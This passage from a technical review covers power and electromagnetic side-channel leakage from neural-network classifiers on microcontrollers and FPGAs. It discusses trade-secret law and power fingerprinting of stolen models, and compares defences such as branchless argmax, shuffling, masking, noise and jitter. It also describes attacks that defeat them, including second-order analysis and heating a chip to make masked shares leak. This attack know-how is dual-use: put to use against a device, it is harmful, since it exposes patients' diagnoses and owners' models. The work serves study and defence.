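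For a small network on a microcontroller, direct recovery is the more serious threat, because it can produce a nearly exact copy and most of the work does not require the device's labels. For a large network, direct recovery is still far too slow, and imitation may be the only practical way to make a copy. A leaked outcome therefore matters most to the owner of a large model that runs on a device the copier can buy but that never reveals its answers. However, large models mostly run on servers whose power consumption a copier cannot measure.

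### Trade-secret law

A company whose model has leaked may sue under trade-secret law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have value because others do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has similar conditions.

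Both laws generally allow reverse engineering. The US act lists theft, bribery and electronic espionage among the improper ways to acquire a secret, but expressly excludes reverse engineering. The EU directive permits the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available or lawfully in someone's possession, unless that person has a valid legal duty, which a contract can create, not to acquire the secret.

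Whether copying a model violates a trade secret therefore depends more on how the copier got access than on the measuring technique. A rival who buys a heart monitor and records its power consumption is testing a lawfully obtained product. Unless a contract forbids this, the monitor's maker would probably have no trade-secret claim. A hospital employee who puts a probe on the hospital's ultrasound machine is in a much weaker position, because the machine belongs to someone else and the employee probably has a duty of confidentiality. The position of a customer on a shared FPGA is less clear, because the customer has a right to use part of the chip and to measure its voltage but has no right to another customer's model.

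Physical leakage could also undermine an owner's claim to have taken reasonable measures. If a company encrypts its stored weights but ignores well-known power attacks, a defendant might argue that the company did not do enough. This argument is probably weak for now, because the laws do not require perfect security and few rivals could recover a commercial network from its power consumption. The argument would be stronger if such attacks became cheap and routine. A court might then also find that competitors could "readily" discover the model by proper means, in which case US law would no longer treat it as a secret.

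Contracts and copyright may still protect a model when trade-secret law does not. A licence that bans reverse engineering, for example, binds the customer who accepts it but may not bind someone who buys the device second-hand.

### Using power traces to identify a copy

Model owners can use the same leakage to look for stolen copies of their models. Meyers proposes using power fingerprints to identify remotely which neural network an FPGA is running. An owner who suspects that a service is using a stolen model would normally send the service test inputs and compare its answers with the original model's. If the service hides its answers, a power fingerprint could provide evidence instead.

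A fingerprint should work best against someone who runs the owner's compiled circuit without permission. Liu and colleagues showed with four versions of one network that emissions depend on the circuit as well as the model, so a thief who recompiles a stolen model may change its fingerprint. A substitute trained on leaked labels also has different weights, so its fingerprint may not resemble the original's at all. The owner also needs power measurements from the suspect's chip. A thief would have no reason to provide them, but a cloud company that rents out FPGAs could take them itself.

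## Ways to hide the outcome and what they cost

Engineers designed most defences against power analysis to protect encryption keys, and later adapted them to protect a network's weights. Such a defence works if it forces the attacker to average an impractical number of traces. It may not stop an attacker who has profiled a similar device and needs only one trace to infer a patient's diagnosis.

### Argmax without branches

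The cheapest defence rewrites the argmax loop so that every pass executes the same instructions:

```
best = score[0]
label = 0
for i = 1 to 9:
    bigger = 1 if score[i] > best, otherwise 0
    mask = -bigger
    best = (score[i] AND mask) OR (best AND NOT mask)
    label = (i AND mask) OR (label AND NOT mask)
```

A 32-bit processor stores −1 as 32 ones and 0 as 32 zeros. ANDing a number with −1 leaves it unchanged, and ANDing it with 0 gives 0. Each pass can therefore keep or replace the maximum without a jump, as long as the program also computes "bigger" without one, for example from the sign of a subtraction. The passes then no longer differ in length. For ten classes, this adds a few instructions to each of nine passes, which is negligible in a network that performs thousands of multiplications.

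The update still affects the data. The mask has a Hamming weight of 32 when the maximum changes and 0 when it does not. Coqueret and colleagues used the same kind of mask to read signs from the electromagnetic emissions of a ReLU function. Some processors can select a value without a mask, but an update still changes the registers. For example, changing the label from 2 (010) to 7 (111) flips two bits, while keeping the same label flips none.

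Hardware measurements confirm that constant timing is not enough. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) tested an FPGA digit classifier that always takes the same number of clock cycles. When its other protection was switched off, a t-test showed clear leakage in the output layer, which includes the search for the highest score.

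### Shuffling the classes

Shuffling leaves the updates visible, but their positions no longer show which classes they belong to. Before each run, the chip puts the ten classes in a random order, and argmax goes through the scores in that order. The table shows two runs with the scores from the earlier example, in which class 7 wins with 6.1.

| Position in the loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
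|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, class | 9 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| New maximum? | start | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Second run, class | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| New maximum? | start | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The last update comes third in one run and tenth in the other. An attacker who assumed the usual order would guess class 2 and then class 9. Over many runs, the winner is equally likely to be in any position, whichever class it is. If no two scores are equal, the whole pattern of updates is also independent of the scores, so it no longer reveals the ranking of the losing classes either. But an attacker who knows that the first run used the order 9, 4, 7 and so on can tell from the third entry that the winner is class 7.

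In their 2025 CHES poster, Wu and colleagues shuffle the output indices with the Fisher-Yates algorithm as a defence and show a power trace from the protected version. They do not report the extra running time, an attacker's success rate against the shuffled loop, or any test of whether the shuffling itself leaks.

Even if the order is secret, a smaller leak remains when the chip converts the winning position back into a label. If the attacker can read the label's Hamming weight perfectly, 0 and 7 are identifiable because no other digit has a weight of 0 or 3. The other eight digits fall into two groups of four, with weights of 1 and 2. If the classes are equally common, the attacker would guess correctly 40% of the time instead of 10%. A designer could remove this difference in weight by replacing the labels with five-bit codes that each contain two ones, since there are exactly ten such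 codes. *Beyond TVLA* notes that researchers have barely studied encodings of this kind as a side-channel defence for neural networks.

#### Protecting the order

The Fisher-Yates algorithm starts at the end of the list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen item at or before its position. To choose among ten items, the program divides a large random number by 10 and uses the remainder, between 0 and 9, to determine the swap. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) explain in *Make Shuffling Great Again* that this division is a weakness, because *BlackJack* had shown that the division's power consumption reveals the numbers involved. An attacker who recovers every remainder can undo the swaps and restore the original order.

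Their solution hides j behind a secret multiplier. For ten items the steps could be as follows:

1. The chip stores a secret pair of numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10, such as 3 and 7.
2. It draws r = 27, which should give j = 7, and a second random number, 4.
3. It computes 27 × 3 + 4 × 10 = 121 and divides by 10, which leaves 1.
4. It multiplies this remainder by 7 and reduces the result modulo 10, which gives j = 7. This step uses only doubling, addition and subtraction, so there is no second division to attack.

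An attacker who reads the division sees 121 and 1, but needs the secret 7 to calculate j.

The protected shuffle takes 2.48 times as long as the ordinary one for 100 items and 3.38 times as long for 1,000. Because multiplications take up most of a layer's running time, the whole layer slows by only 4% with 100 neurons and 0.49% with 1,000. The chip must also store two secret arrays, each about as long as the largest layer.

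Puškáč and colleagues tested the method on a small network running on an ARM Cortex-M4, where they attacked a weight in a neuron with seven inputs. They recovered the whole weight from an unprotected version with 2,000 traces, but only its sign from the protected version with 10,000. They did not first try to recover the shuffled order, so an ordinary Fisher-Yates shuffle might have passed the same test. *Beyond TVLA* also recovered part of a weight from a shuffled network.

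The method would be weaker for a ten-class argmax than for a large layer. Puškáč and colleagues calculate that a layer of 20 neurons has about 2⁴⁵ possible sets of secret multipliers, which would take around a million years to try at one per second. The same formula gives 18,432 sets for ten items, which would take about five hours at the same rate. A remainder of 0 in the third step also reveals immediately that j is 0, because 0 times the secret number is always 0.

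A method that needs less hardware picks a random starting point and then goes through the items in their usual order. Dubey and colleagues used it for the neurons in their 2021 design, and it added only 16 lookup tables, the small blocks of logic that make up an FPGA. They cite a rule that if an operation happens at a given moment in one run out of p, an attacker needs p² times as many traces. That is about a million times as many for a layer of 1,024 neurons, but only 100 times as many for ten classes. The rule applies to attacks that average many traces, and the method offers no protection against someone who can read the starting point from a single trace.

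### Masking

Masking randomises the numbers themselves. Suppose a score is 90 and the chip works with whole numbers from 0 to 255, starting again from 0 after 255. The chip draws a random number, say 200, and stores the score as two shares, 200 and 146. Their sum is 346, which wraps around to 90. In the next run the shares might be 17 and 73. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so it reveals nothing about the score.

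The chip can add masked numbers without revealing them. Suppose it adds 25, stored as the shares 60 and 221, to 90, stored as 200 and 146. It adds the first shares to get 4 and the second shares to get 111, wrapping around at 256. The new shares add up to 115, the correct answer. The chip can also multiply a masked number by a known weight by multiplying each share separately.

Comparing two scores is harder, because the answer depends on both shares of both scores. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *MaskedNet*, solved this by rearranging the inequality. If one score has shares a₁ and a₂ and the other has b₁ and b₂, then

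a₁ + a₂ ≥ b₁ + b₂ is the same as (a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) ≥ 0

For example, a score of 61 might be split into shares 100 and −39, and a score of 30 into shares 45 and −15. The chip computes 100 + 15 = 115 and −39 − 45 = −84. It then needs only the sign of 115 + (−84), which it finds without completing the addition. To do this, it works out the carry from one bit to the next and combines each carry with a fresh random bit.

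*MaskedNet* masks the comparisons but does not describe masking the record of which class is ahead. Its successor, *BoMaNet* (2020), was the first fully masked neural-network accelerator, and the 2021 paper by Dubey and colleagues extends it. In this design, the chip subtracts each new score from the current maximum in masked form. The sign of the result, also in shares, controls two masked selectors, one for the maximum and one for the class number, so no part of the circuit handles the unmasked class number during the search. If the winner is class 7 (0111 in binary), the chip might store it as the shares 1010 and 1101, which give 0111 when combined bit by bit with exclusive-or.

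A later design, described by Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues in *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, puts the masked circuits in a coprocessor that developers can program in C. Developers can turn masking on or off for each layer, because an unmasked layer runs about twice as fast. When the researchers turned masking off only for the output layer, the t-test detected leakage there but not in the hidden layer before it. A developer who wanted to save time and cared only about protecting the weights might leave the output layer unmasked, for example if its weights were public, but this would expose the classifier's decision.

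Masking also works in software. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) presents a library of masked operations for ordinary processors. With fresh random numbers for every operation, fully connected networks ran about 30 times slower than unprotected ones. Reusing random numbers within a layer reduced the slowdown to about 5.5 times, and convolutional networks slowed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3. Classification accuracy changed by at most a third of a percentage point.

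Their published classifier stops at the masked scores. A program that combined the shares and then ran an ordinary argmax loop would bring back the original leak. Masking the argmax as well should add little computation. Their masked comparison for max-pooling takes 298 basic operations instead of 4, so the nine comparisons needed to find the highest of ten scores would take about 2,700. Their masked network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons takes 5.8 million processor cycles. Keeping track of the winning class would add more operations, but the total should still be well under 1% of the network's running time.

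Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a custom chip that uses threshold implementation, a form of masking in which no single piece of circuitry receives all the shares of a value. The chip, described in *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters And Inputs*, measures 0.159 square millimetres and runs at 125 MHz. It also protects inputs against horizontal attacks, which combine measurements from many moments in one trace and could therefore expose the outcome too.

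The table compares the costs and tests of these designs.

| Design | Cost compared with no masking | Traces in the main test | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet*, FPGA | 2.7 times the lookup tables, 2.3 times the clock cycles | 100,000 | Comparisons masked |
| Dubey and colleagues, 2021, FPGA | 4.7 times the lookup tables, 1.03 times the clock cycles | 2 million | Class number stays in shares |
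| Dubey and colleagues, coprocessor | About twice the clock cycles | 1 million per group | In shares if the output layer is masked |
| Athanasiou and colleagues, software | 2.3 to 5.6 times the running time | 1 million | Stops at masked scores |
| MIT chip | 64% more area, 5.5 times the energy | Over 2 million | Not described |

Some of these tests covered only part of a product. Athanasiou and colleagues used a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs to keep the traces short. A separate computer supplied the random numbers, so the test did not cover leakage from generating them.

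#### How masking fails

An attacker can combine information about both shares. Against *MaskedNet*, an ordinary attack on the weights succeeded with 200 traces when masking was off and failed with 100,000 traces when it was on. The researchers then subtracted the average from every reading and squared the result, which turns a difference in spread into a difference in mean. This second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700 traces. The software by Athanasiou and colleagues also showed second-order leakage. Splitting each value into three or more shares makes such attacks harder but adds more overhead.

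Masking protects an outcome much better when the trace is noisy. Suppose a diagnosis is a single bit, split into two shares, and the attacker reads each share correctly 60% of the time from one trace. Combining the readings gives the right diagnosis when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the attacker reads each share with 90% accuracy, the combined result is right 82% of the time.

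Real circuits can also combine shares by accident. Signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, so its output may briefly depend on both shares of a secret. Dubey and colleagues added registers that make the signals arrive together. A version without them, which uses less hardware, began to leak after about 270,000 traces.

Heat can also cause leakage. In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt ModuloNET, another masked design from the *MaskedNet* team. After they fixed a flaw in how it stored shares in memory, they found no first-order leakage under normal conditions. They then heated the chip by repeatedly writing alternating ones and zeros into the memory that holds its input images, which produced leakage that they used to extract secret weights. An outside heat source also worked, and someone spying on a patient would need one because they cannot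 choose the patient's scan.

### Noise, delays and restricted access

Added noise may hide outcomes better than it hides weights. If the readings for two labels are two standard deviations apart, an attacker with one reading guesses correctly 84% of the time. Doubling the noise lowers this to 69%. Someone attacking a weight can offset the extra noise by averaging four times as many traces, but someone with a single trace of a patient's scan cannot. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a defence that generates noise with a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches continuously. This uses more energy, which is a particular problem for a battery-powered device.

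Balanced logic is meant to keep power consumption constant instead. Each gate is paired with another that produces the opposite result, and both start every cycle at 0, so exactly one of the two switches whatever the data. In practice the two sides never match perfectly. *MaskedNet* used balanced logic for the sign of its masked numbers, and a test could still distinguish positive from negative after 40,000 traces.

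Random delays, or jitter, move an operation to a different moment in each trace. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this idea to neural networks. Delays make profiling harder, but Sanjaya and colleagues describe an attack on encryption that uses a convolutional network to interpret misaligned traces. Against an attacker who reads the argmax loop by eye, delays may help only if they look like extra passes through the loop.

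How well a physical barrier works depends on where the attacker measures. A metal shield blocks electromagnetic emissions but doesn't stop an attacker from putting a probe on the supply line. A filter on the supply line smooths out rapid changes in the current, but not for a sensor inside the same FPGA, which is on the chip's side of the filter. Restricting access to energy counters, as Intel did in 2020, adds almost no overhead but stops only attacks made through software.

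### What the tests did not cover

Most of these masking projects treated the weights as the secret. Dubey and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, and they leave the privacy of inputs out of scope. Athanasiou and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees the outputs, so neither project has an outcome to hide. Dubey and colleagues still kept the class number in shares, to stop an attacker from using the known result to work backwards to the weights.

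The t-tests provide some indirect evidence about outcomes. They compared one fixed image with random ones, and the output layer passed when masking was on. The coprocessor test used a million traces per group, so a t below 4.5 means the measured gap was less than 0.0064 standard deviations. If two labels differed by that much, an attacker with one reading would guess correctly about 50.1% of the time.

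Comparing a fixed image with random images is a weak test of whether the decision leaks, because the network may give many of the random images the same label as the fixed one. Sanjaya and colleagues cite work showing that such tests cannot reliably detect leakage in masked designs. Training an attack classifier to recover labels from the protected device would be a more direct test. The *MaskedNet* team left profiled attacks as an open problem, and the later FPGA and software papers relied on t-tests or attacks on weights.

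The more serious gap is in the input layer, where the t-test detected leakage in both the 2021 design and the coprocessor even with masking on, because the chip loads each pixel before splitting it into shares. This leak is harmless if only the weights are secret, but in a medical device it may reveal the scan, and with it the likely diagnosis. Preparing the shares in advance removed the leak in the coprocessor experiments, so a product would need to mask the data before it reaches the classifier, ideally at the sensor.

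The last layer needs protection as well as argmax. Sanjaya and Mishra deleted the argmax segment from their traces and found that protecting argmax alone would not be enough.

### After the decision

Masking can hide a label only until something needs to use it. In the coprocessor experiments, a computer connected to the board reads back the final classification. A medical device could instead encrypt the two shares separately and send both to the doctor's computer, which would combine them. The device would then never handle the unmasked diagnosis, although the encryption would need its own protection against power analysis.

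Splitting the label into shares does not hide it if the device has to act on the result. For example, a scanner that takes a second, more detailed image whenever the label is "malignant" must combine the shares to decide, and the second scan lasts seconds and uses far more power than the argmax loop. Changing the brightness of a screen, writing a longer log entry or waking another processor could also reveal the label.

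The scanner could take the second image of every patient and discard the ones it does not need, but this would take more time and, for some types of scan, expose patients to extra radiation. A fall sensor could send a message after every classification, but this would drain its battery faster. At one classification every ten seconds, it would send 8,640 messages a day, nearly all of them reporting that nothing has happened. Sending one message a minute reduces this to 1,440 but can delay the alarm by up to a minute. A smart lock cannot hide the outcome in this way, because its motor has to run when it recognises the owner and only then.
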